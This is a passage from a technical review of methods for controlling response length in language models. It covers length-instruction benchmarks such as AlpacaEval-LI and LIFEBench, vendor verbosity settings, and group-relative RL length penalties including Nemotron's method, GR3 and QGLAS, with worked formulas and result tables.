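To test whether models follow length limits, the researchers added limits to the prompts of AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. For each AlpacaEval prompt, they took answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, then used the shortest answer as the baseline for comparison and its word count as the limit. The resulting benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI, has 802 prompts, because three of the original 805 already asked for a particular length. MT-Bench-LI has 240 prompts, made by adding three limits to the opening question of each of MT-Bench's 80 conversations.

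An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, GPT-4, which is not given the limit, compares it with the baseline. The baseline is exactly as long as the limit allows, so a model cannot win by writing a longer answer. It may still gain by using the full limit, since GPT-4's bias toward longer answers remains. The violation rate also counts an answer one word over the limit the same as one twice as long as allowed.

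The leading models of 2024 often exceeded stated length limits. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did so on 49.3% of AlpacaEval-LI prompts, GPT-4o on 39.0% and Claude 3 Opus on 37.0%. Llama 3 70B, an open model, exceeded the limit on only 10.2%. GPT-4 Turbo did shorten its answers, from an average of 277 words on ordinary AlpacaEval to 187 with a limit, but often not by enough.

### Results of LIFT

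The researchers applied LIFT to four Llama models and compared it with ordinary DPO on the original pairs. The table gives the AlpacaEval-LI results. The fifth column is the win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit, which estimates how often a model won when it was not disqualified.

| Starting model | Training | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit | Mean words |
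|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base | DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13% | 216 |
| Llama 2 70B Base | LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 15% | 151 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 12% | 135 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | LIFT | 2.7% | 14.2% | 15% | 140 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 12% | 202 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 12% | 153 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 27% | 143 |
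| Llama 3 8B Instruct | LIFT | 3.1% | 25.6% | 26% | 161 |

LIFT sharply reduced violations in the two base models, which had not previously been trained to follow instructions. It also tripled the win rate of Llama 2 70B Base. Most of that gain came from having fewer answers disqualified, since the win rate among answers within the limit barely changed. This comparison is rough because the two versions of the model complied on different prompts, but it suggests that LIFT taught the model to obey length limits without making its answers much better or worse. On MT-Bench-LI, violations by Llama 2 70B Base fell from 60.8% to 10.0%. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved little on AlpacaEval-LI because it already obeyed most limits.

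As the last column shows, both chat models wrote slightly more with LIFT than with DPO, yet broke fewer limits. This suggests that they didn't simply learn to write less. In one example, a user asks for help with handwriting, and Llama 3 8B Instruct answers in 12, 31 and 70 words under limits of 20, 40 and 80, and in 456 words without a limit.

A further test made the limits progressively stricter by multiplying them by 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, which turns a 150-word limit into a 15-word one. Llama 2 70B Base trained with DPO broke almost all of the strictest limits, and R-DPO, the length-penalized version, followed a similar trend. With LIFT, violations stayed below 10% at every step. Most limits in the training data were between 50 and 300 words, whereas nearly all of the strictest test limits were below 50, so the model followed limits that were rare in its training. The test counted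 only violations, so it doesn't show whether the very short answers were useful.

### What the method leaves open

LIFT does not consistently shorten answers when the prompt states no length limit. On ordinary AlpacaEval, average answers grew from 211 words with DPO to 220 with LIFT for Llama 2 70B Base, and from 218 to 242 for the chat version. They shrank from 188 to 158 for Llama 3 8B Base, and from 308 to 285 for the instruct version. The researchers report no loss of quality on these prompts, but the length-controlled win rate for Llama 2 70B Chat fell from 23.3% to 20.5%. For that model they cite the raw win rate, which rose from 12.6% to 12.9%. The length-controlled win rate rose for the other three models.

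The training also covers only one kind of instruction, a maximum word count that is always phrased the same way. The researchers leave minimum lengths, other units and users' own phrasing to later work. Units matter because people think in words, while the cost of an answer depends on tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) therefore adapts a later benchmark to use token limits.

The same experiments showed a weakness in the length-controlled win rate, which is supposed to estimate performance at equal length. Changing only the requested length moved the score of the LIFT-trained Llama 3 8B Instruct between 23% and 29%. At the best setting, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model. The researchers conclude that developers can still manipulate the measure through length. Part of the variation may be legitimate, though, because an answer cut to a tenth of its normal limit usually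 contains less of what the user needs. Either way, a difference of a few points between two models may reflect the lengths of their answers.

### How well newer models obey

Much of the later research asks for an exact length, which is harder than staying under a maximum. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on 360 tasks in English and Chinese. Each task came with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and with three kinds of instruction: exactly, at most and at least. For exact lengths, the score depends on the relative error $d$, which is positive when the answer is too long:

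$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5d} & \text{if } d < 0 \\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{if } d \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

An answer 10% too long scores 82, and one 10% too short scores 61. The benchmark penalizes long answers less because a user can delete the extra text.

When prompts asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. The best was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with 75.4. When prompts set a maximum length, 19 models scored above 90, including GPT-4o with 97.0. GPT-4o's high score is consistent with its frequent violations on AlpacaEval-LI, because every limit there was deliberately tight, while almost any ordinary answer stays under 8,192 words.

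The researchers attribute many failures to models' inability to tell how many words they have written. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this with newer models. They asked for texts with an exact word count, between 10 and 500, that also contained a few required words or phrases. On the first attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.2% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 7.3%. A program then told the model its word count, how many words to add or remove, and which required phrases were missing. After up to eight revisions, the success rates were 99.6% and 99.0%. When software does the counting, these models can adjust a text precisely. Weaker models often can't. Qwen3 32B, for example, reached only 30.0%.

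Reasoning before the answer might help a model plan its length, but the evidence is mixed. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised compliance by 5.3 percentage points on instructions that require counting or coordinating the whole answer, but lowered it by 8.5 points on those that require an exact local form, such as avoiding commas. In the *LIFEBench* results for exact lengths, reasoning raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 55.4 to 61.3 but lowered that of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 48.4 to 44.0.

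For a simple maximum, the best recent evidence comes from long documents. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, gave twenty models packets of ten to twelve documents about fictional military crises and asked for a planning brief of no more than 3,000 words. The prompt warned that graders would not see anything beyond the limit. Even so, 289 of 660 briefs (44%) were too long in the main runs, and the models differed enormously:

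| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Mean words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 2,090 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 of 30 | 2,819 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 30 | 3,155 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 29 of 30 | 4,569 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 |

GPT-6 Astra wrote 7,084 words on average without a limit, so the instruction cut its briefs by two thirds. Its score also fell, from 0.562 to 0.485 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. The limit is unusually hard to meet in this task because the same prompt requires twelve sections and thorough, specific writing. Failure rates on everyday requests are probably lower. But stronger models don't always obey word limits. Claude Opus 5 had the third-best score in the main comparison and broke the limit nine times out of ten.

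A length limit has to be chosen with care, because models tend to use most of the length it allows and can obey it while still writing too much. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares critiques of artworks by people, who wrote 54 words on average, with critiques by models that can process images. Without a stated length, the models wrote three to seven times as much as people. When the prompt asked for 50 to 150 words, the models' averages ranged from 112 to 160 words. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B always stayed within the requested range, while three older models did so less than half the time. When the prompt asked for 30 to 60 words, the averages fell to between 48 and 118.

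### Rewarding the requested length

*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO instead of preference pairs to train models to hit a requested length. It uses the same length-only reward as Singhal and colleagues, except that the reward never falls below zero and the target comes from the prompt. If the prompt asks for 100 words, an answer of 80 or 120 words earns 0.8, so unlike LIFT, the method also discourages answers that are much too short.

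GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so an answer far from the requested length can still get a large advantage. If three answers to a request for 100 words have 300 words and the fourth has 180, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.2. The fourth answer is 80% too long, but its advantage is +1.73, the same as for the only correct answer in a group of four on a mathematics problem. The researchers therefore add a second exercise that does not depend on the group. The model is shown a text it has written, asked how many words the text contains, and trained on the correct number. This exercise has the most weight early in training and is phased out by the end.

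The training data contained 8,732 requests for texts of 10 to 4,000 words. Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scores on three length benchmarks rose by an average of 20.9 points, 4.6 points more than with the strongest alternative based on reinforcement learning. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by 1.45 points. The extra counting exercise seems to help, but the method has not yet shown the same benefit in larger models, which start with higher scores.

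### Verbosity settings and instructions

Most users never state a word limit, so developers often set one for them. In 2024, Claude 3's system prompt included instructions to give concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones.

OpenAI also offers developers a separate verbosity setting, which its reference page *Class ResponseTextConfig* lists with the values low, medium and high. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives medium as the default and recommends starting with low for concise answers. The setting describes a style and does not guarantee a particular number of words.

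In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one user complains that the low verbosity setting has no effect. A reply suggests that the model receives the setting as a number from 1 to 10 in its hidden instructions. This is unofficial and may be wrong. If it is right, the setting relies on the same principle as LIFT, since the model receives the desired length in its prompt and must have learned how to use it.

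A prompt that gives the right length with one model may need changing for the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 guide warned that the model could be so concise that its answers were incomplete, but also that it was occasionally verbose. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as tending towards detailed, formatted responses and tells developers to specify the style they want.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the model's answers run longer than those of earlier Opus models. Lowering the effort setting mainly reduces how much the model thinks and does not reliably shorten the answer. Anthropic recommends a short request for concise answers, which it describes as effective, with a reminder near the end if the system prompt is long. Reports and other files the model writes need a separate instruction about length.

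## Penalizing length relative to other answers to the same prompt

A length limit in the prompt works only if someone knows how long the answer should be. Without that knowledge, a penalty can compare each answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same prompt instead of with a fixed number of tokens. GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt, and their lengths show how much text the model currently uses for it. NVIDIA trained a released model this way in 2025. In March 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a version that multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting from it.

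### How a fixed budget treats hard and easy prompts

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, contains a typical fixed penalty. It adds the following term to the reward for a correct answer:

$$R_{\mathrm{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

These numbers apply to every prompt. A 300-token answer to an arithmetic problem could grow fiftyfold without being penalized, while a correct solution to a competition problem would lose 0.88 points if it needed 20,000 tokens.

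A tighter limit does more harm on hard prompts than on easy ones. Li and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was 32.5%, compared with 41.0% under ordinary GRPO. On the easier MATH-500, its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 87.2%.

A constant deduction per token can fail in the opposite way. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and is too weak to remove padding on easy ones. The paper's results only partly fit this account. Training a model of the same size with a length deduction shortened its solutions to the school problems in GSM8K from 1,683 tokens to 421 and lowered its accuracy from 81.2% to 76.1%. On AIME 2025, its solutions shrank by only 16% and its accuracy rose from 21.9% to 23.3%, though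 training without the deduction raised accuracy to 25.0%. In this experiment, the penalty was too strong for the easiest problems. One likely reason is that most answers to an easy problem are correct, so their rewards differ mainly because of length.

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) put a target length in the prompt and reward the model for meeting it. Their L1-Exact method gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 0.0003 points for each token above or below the target, so missing by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. On mathematics problems, the trained model missed its target by about 3% on average, and its accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the same model trained without a target. Whoever writes the prompt has to choose the target, and for a given target the model uses the same number of tokens on an easy problem as on a hard one.

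Comparing answers within a group sets a standard of length that fits each prompt. Suppose answers to an arithmetic question average 300 tokens and answers to a competition problem average 12,000. A penalty based on the ratio of an answer's length to the average treats a 600-token answer to the first like a 24,000-token answer to the second, because both are twice the average.

### Nemotron 3 Nano

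*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an NVIDIA reasoning model with 31.6 billion parameters, of which about 3.2 billion are active at a time. Near the end of training, the developers used chat prompts and a reward model that compares two answers and scores the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Scoring every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so the developers arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one with the next, which took 16. An answer's base reward is its average score across its two comparisons.

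Responses quickly became longer, mostly because the model reasoned more before answering. The reward model received only the final answers, so it could not have favored long reasoning directly. NVIDIA concludes that this was not reward hacking. The model had learned that more reasoning led to better scores, but chat prompts usually do not need much reasoning.

The remedy, Group Relative Length Control, scores the reasoning and the final answer separately. For each of the two parts, the shortest text in the group gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the others fall in between:

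$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w_i = w_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of that part in response $i$, and $N$ is the number of responses. The full reward is

$$R_i = R_i^{\mathrm{base}} + \lambda^{\mathrm{think}}\,\tilde w_i^{\mathrm{think}} + \lambda^{\mathrm{answer}}\,\tilde w_i^{\mathrm{answer}} + \beta^{\mathrm{think}} b_i^{\mathrm{think}} + \beta^{\mathrm{answer}} b_i^{\mathrm{answer}}$$

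The terms $b_i$ are the bonus for high-quality answers. $b_i^{\mathrm{think}}$ is 1 if response $i$ has the shortest reasoning in the group and its base reward reaches the group's 80th percentile, and 0 otherwise. $b_i^{\mathrm{answer}}$ is defined the same way for the length of the final answer. NVIDIA set all four coefficients to 0.5.

If four responses have reasoning of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, their weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. These average 0.56, so the rewards change by +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. If the response with 1,000 tokens is also among the most helpful, it gains another 0.5. A response that is shortest in both parts and earns both bonuses scores 2 points (half the range of the helpfulness scale) higher than an equally helpful one that is longest in both.

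Only the bonus depends on quality, so the response with 1,000 tokens gains 0.22 points even if it is the least helpful of the four. The difference in points between the shortest and longest reasoning is always 0.5, whether their lengths differ by 10 tokens or 10,000. NVIDIA subtracts the average weight to preserve the overall reward scale, but this has no effect on GRPO's advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward anyway.

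NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during this training without a loss of accuracy. The figure covers the whole mechanism, so it does not separate the effects of the weights and the bonus. The formula also has no length below which it stops favoring shorter answers. If every response shrinks by half, the weights stay the same and the shortest response still gains as much as before. Only the helpfulness scores can stop the model from cutting useful text.

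### Overlong filtering and a penalty that changes in cycles

Developers also set a maximum length for generation during training, mainly to limit computing costs. A response that reaches this limit is cut off before it gives a result, and developers usually penalize it even if its reasoning was sound. Overlong filtering instead leaves such responses out of the loss, so the model isn't trained on them. In *DAPO*, this change raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. The soft penalty, introduced after another change, raised it from 38% to 41%. *Nemotron 3 Nano* also reports better results on reasoning benchmarks with overlong filtering, which its developers used with a 49,000-token limit when training on tasks such as mathematics.

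The drawback of overlong filtering is that the model is no longer penalized for exceeding the length limit. *VL Norm* (2025), a study of how to weight answers of different lengths in the loss, tested overlong filtering and the soft penalty on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Overlong filtering produced the longest responses and the soft penalty the shortest, and neither was effective.

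*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a later NVIDIA model for voice assistants and game characters. The developers started from Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it and limited responses to 4,096 tokens with reasoning and 1,024 without. Both the reasoning and the final answers grew considerably during training. The developers brought length under control by raising the group-relative penalties in the chat part of the training and switching off overlong filtering in the rest. They then found that tightening and loosening the penalties in cycles, while switching the filtering on and off, improved accuracy and still kept responses shorter.

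Alternating between loose and tight length penalties may help because the loose phases let the model discover solutions that need more text, and the tight phases then shorten them. NVIDIA doesn't report the timing of the cycles or a comparison with a constant penalty, so the advantage of cycling remains an observation from engineering practice.

The finished model wrote fewer tokens on average across 21 benchmarks than either Gemma-4-E4B-it or Qwen3.5-4B. It scored 82.5, compared with Gemma's 80.0, on NVIDIA's own brevity test, which averages scores for quality and conciseness. Its score for emotional understanding fell slightly, from 41.2 to 39.4. The same training also taught the model to use tools and follow instructions, so length control does not account for all of these changes.

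### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

Li and colleagues' method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), replaces the deduction with a factor:

$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot S_i, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$, and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, an answer half that length keeps 86%, and an answer twice that length keeps 60%.

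Two propositions explain the difference from a subtractive penalty. The first is the earlier advantage formula for the reward $R + \lambda S$, in which the length term has weight $\lambda$ regardless of the answer's quality.

The second concerns the product $RS$. Let $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ be the group averages of the task reward and the length score. One can split the length score into its average and its deviation, $S = \mu_S + (S - \mu_S)$, and multiply both parts by $R$. The average of $RS$ is $\mu_R\mu_S + \sigma_{RS}$, where $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance of reward and length score within the group. Subtracting this average gives

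$$\mu_S\,(R - \mu_R) + R\,(S - \mu_S) - \sigma_{RS}$$

The weight on the length deviation is now the answer's own reward, $R$, so it is zero for answers with zero reward and largest for those with the highest reward.

The table gives the advantages that GRPO would compute for four example answers with an average length of 1,500 tokens. The subtractive penalty deducts $0.1\,\ell_i/\bar\ell$, and the multiplicative one uses $\alpha = 0.33$.

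| Length in tokens | All wrong, subtractive | All wrong, multiplicative | All correct, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +1.07 | 0 | +1.21 |
| 1,000 | +0.53 | 0 | +0.47 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 3,000 | −1.60 | 0 | −1.52 |

When all four answers are wrong, the subtractive penalty still makes the shortest one much more likely. The multiplicative penalty leaves all four rewards at zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. As a result, the model can't raise its reward by giving up early on problems it can't solve.

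Multiplication does not provide this protection when all answers to a prompt are correct, because the advantages then depend only on length, as they do with subtraction. Li and colleagues discard these groups during training.

The protection is also complete only when the reward is exactly zero. If all four answers earn 0.2 instead of 1, the rescaled rewards and their standard deviation are both a fifth as large, so the advantages are the same as in the last column. A group of equally poor answers therefore gets the same push towards brevity as a group of equally good ones. Li and colleagues describe length control under GR3 as weak when rewards are low, but this applies to comparisons between answers within a group.

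### Penalizing only correct answers

Reasoning models usually train on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Many length penalties for these models apply only to correct answers, so that the model gains nothing by shortening wrong ones. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model did gain by shortening its wrong answers.

Li and colleagues compare earlier penalties in a table of formulas. The following version adds L1-Max, which Aggarwal and Welleck trained for prompts that state a maximum, and NVIDIA's method:

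| Method | Length standard | Treatment of wrong or poor answers |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Fixed limit | Same penalty as for correct answers |
| L1-Exact | Target in the prompt | Same penalty as for correct answers |
| L1-Max | Limit in the prompt | No penalty, since the reward is already zero |
| Kimi k1.5 | Shortest and longest answer in the group | Penalty only for the longer ones |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Shortest and longest answer in the group | Same penalty as for good answers, but no bonus |
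| GR3 | Average length in the group | Penalty in proportion to the reward |

L1-Max already multiplies correctness by a length factor:

$$R = c \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n - \ell) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the limit, and $\ell$ is the answer's length. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the model trained without a limit and often needed far fewer tokens than L1-Exact, sometimes only half as many. The developers of HyperCLOVA X THINK, a Korean reasoning model, combined the two methods. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), they trained for about 300 steps with L1-Exact to teach the model to control its length, then for about 100 steps with L1-Max to shorten its reasoning where possible.

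Multiplying by length was therefore not new in 2026. Li and colleagues show in an appendix that, with rewards of 0 and 1, it is mathematically the same as penalizing length only in correct answers. Its distinct advantage is in chat training, where rewards vary continuously and no clear line separates correct answers from wrong ones. When Li and colleagues separated them at various reward thresholds, every version scored below ordinary GRPO, and answers became shorter than the starting model's.

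The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, on predicting shopping queries, optimizes length only among outputs that pass several quality checks, rather than a single threshold. Training for quality alone gave a median reasoning length of 62 tokens and 73.2% good queries, compared with 14 tokens and 78.6% under the complete reward. The complete reward differed in other ways too, so the length rule may not explain the gain in quality.

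The penalty for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lies between the two approaches. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, give a correct answer a length score of

$$S_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A wrong answer gets the same score if that score is negative, and zero otherwise. A wrong answer therefore never gets a positive score for being short, but it can still lose points for being long. If the four answers in the earlier example are all wrong, their scores are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. GRPO would turn these into advantages of +0.58 for the three shorter answers and −1.73 for the longest.

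Li and colleagues report that training collapsed when they tried this penalty, and they omit its results. They blame the collapse on adding the penalty to the reward and not restricting it to correct answers. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Du and colleagues trained their own model successfully with the penalty, after a first phase without it. NVIDIA's weights are the Kimi score plus 0.5 and apply in full to poor answers, yet Nemotron 3 Nano didn't collapse. Helpfulness scores probably produce fewer groups with identical rewards than right-or-wrong marking does, so length alone determines the advantages less often.

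### Restricting the penalty is not enough

A length penalty can sharply reduce accuracy even when it compares answers within a group and applies only to correct ones. Li and colleagues tested one such penalty, designed by Arora and Zanette, which measures how many standard deviations an answer's length is above or below the group average. At the stronger of two settings, accuracy on MATH-500 was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for GRPO, while accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at 41.3%. In one sample, the model answered a question about rotating a complex number with a single line of faulty algebra.

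Li and colleagues attribute the damage to dividing by the standard deviation. When a model is confident, its answers to an easy question have nearly the same length. If the standard deviation is 5 tokens, an answer with 5 extra tokens counts as unusually long. On a hard problem, the standard deviation may be 3,000 tokens, so an answer can exceed the average by 1,000 tokens with little penalty. GR3 avoids this by dividing by the average length, which does not shrink towards zero as the answers become more similar in length.

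Results from Peng and colleagues suggest that the standard deviation is not the only cause. Their method, DDCA, also divides by the standard deviation, but calculates it only over correct answers, and then multiplies the length term by the share of answers that are correct. The penalty is therefore strongest on easy problems, where it should do the most harm under Li and colleagues' explanation. Yet accuracy on GSM8K was 85.0%, against 85.1% without a penalty, and the average solution shrank from 1,921 tokens to 1,211. Across four benchmarks, DDCA used 19% fewer tokens with slightly higher accuracy (68.5% against 68.1%).

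GR3 also leaves out groups in which every answer is correct, where a length penalty has the most influence on easy problems. If the rival penalty trained on those groups, part of GR3's advantage may come from this filter rather than from its formula.

Peng and colleagues raise a separate objection that penalties applied only to correct answers punish those answers too harshly. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and average 4,000 tokens. The 12 wrong answers count as zeros in the group's average reward, so the formula in effect compares each correct answer with 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000.

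The effect is milder than this suggests. With a deduction of $\gamma$ per token, a share $p$ of correct answers and an average correct length $\bar L$, a correct answer of average length differs from the group's average reward by

$$(1 - p)\,(1 - \gamma \bar L)$$

This is positive whenever the answer's own reward is positive, so training still makes the answer more likely. The wrong answers also don't change the gap in reward between two correct answers. The larger risk is a group with few or no wrong answers, where length determines most of the advantage.

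### Choosing the strength of the GR3 penalty

A strong penalty could make a model less likely to repeat its best answers. Li and colleagues considered requiring every answer with the top reward to keep a positive advantage, but this is impossible when almost all answers earn the top reward. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so the longest correct answers must have negative advantages however small $\alpha$ is.

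They settled for protecting a typical good answer. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward in the group, an answer with that reward and average length should score at least as much as the group's average rescaled reward:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1 + \alpha} \ge \mu_{\hat R}$$

In a short trial at the start of training, they measured how often this condition held for various values of $\alpha$. They then chose the largest value for which it held consistently, for example in at least 99.9% of cases.

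For mathematics and code, Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.33$, so a correct answer of average length earns 0.752. The average reward of a group can't exceed its share of correct answers, so the condition always holds when at most 12 of 16 answers are correct. When all are correct, it fails unless they have the same length. In the earlier table, for example, the correct answer of average length has an advantage of −0.15. Li and colleagues discard such groups for this reason.

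For chat, they used $\alpha = 0.00133$, about 250 times smaller. Chat answers often have similar rewards, so even a small deduction can push the best one below the average. The method lets developers choose $\alpha$ with a test instead of guessing, but they have to run the test for each kind of task.

### Results in mathematics, code and chat

Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-7B for mathematics and code, and Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode for chat. The table gives each model's score with its average number of tokens in brackets.

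| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| MATH-500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| MultiPL-E (code) | 69.7 (4,121) | 71.1 (4,794) | 70.9 (2,127) |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
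| AlpacaEval, length-controlled (chat) | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

On three mathematics benchmarks, models trained with GR3 used 28 to 65% fewer tokens than models trained with GRPO and scored higher. The savings were largest on MATH-500, the easiest of the three, where a penalty that adapts to each problem should save the most. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter solutions also help the model learn, because the reward then applies to fewer irrelevant tokens. On one problem about a spinning figure skater, the GRPO model kept rechecking the same arithmetic and never gave a final answer, while the GR3 model checked its result once and stopped.

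The chat results are the strongest evidence for the method. Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, and the judge usually gives longer answers higher scores, yet GR3 scored 2.2 points more than GRPO with half as many tokens. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the two methods were level on Arena-Hard, but GR3 reached 44.1% on AlpacaEval, while GRPO scored below the starting model.

During chat training with GR3, answers first became longer and then shorter. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model first improving quality and then removing excess text. Their method of computing the chat reward probably contributes. They subtract a reference answer's score from each answer's score and apply the function $\sigma$, which maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1.

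An answer twice the average length must get a higher original score from the reward model to break even with an answer of average length. If the shorter answer's reward is 0.5, a lead of 0.003 points is enough. At a reward of 0.99, the longer answer needs a lead of 0.14 points. At 0.999, no lead is large enough, because the reward cannot exceed 1. The required lead therefore rises steeply as the model's answers surpass the reference answers, even though $\alpha$ stays the same.

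### Is there really no trade-off?

The title of Li and colleagues' paper promises to tackle length inflation "without trade-offs". Their own experiments with different values of $\alpha$ show that a trade-off remains within GR3. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they obtained these results:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0% | 16,531 | 83.9% | 5,399 |
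| GRPO | 39.6% | 13,054 | 85.6% | 7,138 |
| GR3, $\alpha = 1$ | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% | 848 |
| GR3, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% | 1,705 |
| GR3, $\alpha = 0.33$ | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
| GR3, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% | 3,419 |

On AIME 2024, shortening solutions to about 8,400 tokens did not reduce accuracy. Below that length, accuracy fell quickly, and at $\alpha = 1$ the model did worse on MATH-500 than before training. The claim is therefore fair when GR3 with a well-chosen $\alpha$ is compared with ordinary GRPO, but it does not mean that a developer can shorten answers further without losing accuracy. On the code benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model also scored slightly lower with GR3 than with GRPO, although differences of less than one point may be due to chance.

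The method also requires rewards that are never negative. Both propositions assume rewards between 0 and 1, but many reward models give poor answers negative scores. If two answers score −2 and $\alpha$ is 0.33, the penalty changes the score of the one of average length to −1.50 and the score of the one twice as long to −1.20, so it favors the longer answer. The same happens to wrong answers if a developer scores them −1 instead of 0.

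Li and colleagues say that multiplication extends naturally to any reward scale. This is true if all rewards are multiplied by a positive number, but not if a constant is added to them. Scoring wrong and correct answers as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1 makes no difference to ordinary GRPO, but under GR3 it applies the length penalty to wrong answers too. The function $\sigma$ solves the problem of negative scores in chat, but developers then need a reference answer for every prompt, and the quality of that answer affects how strong the penalty is.

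The benchmarks also limit the claim. Mathematics and coding problems are graded on whether the result is correct, so a model can drop explanations without losing points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a 3-point lead is less certain than it looks, even with 32 attempts at each problem. Both chat benchmarks rely on a language model's overall preference and do not check whether a shorter answer has lost a caveat or a useful detail. Li and colleagues advise developers to watch for answers that are too short in safety-critical fields, where people may need the complete reasoning to verify a result.

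## Letting quality decide first and length second

GR3 scales the length penalty with an answer's reward, but it still changes the rewards before the algorithm compares the answers in a group. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue that length should count only after that comparison. Their method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), computes every advantage from the quality reward alone, then adds a bonus to short answers whose advantage is already positive. Length can therefore change how strongly training encourages a good answer, but not whether training encourages it. "Quality" here means only the score that a reward model or judge gives.

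### How a bonus for one answer can count against another

An advantage depends on how far an answer's reward lies above or below the group's average, so a length bonus for one answer affects all the others. Take four answers of similar quality, and suppose that D is short and earns a bonus of 0.08:

| Answer | Reward | Margin over the average | Reward with bonus | Margin with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
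| A | 0.60 | +0.035 | 0.60 | +0.015 |
| B | 0.58 | +0.015 | 0.58 | −0.005 |
| C | 0.55 | −0.015 | 0.55 | −0.035 |
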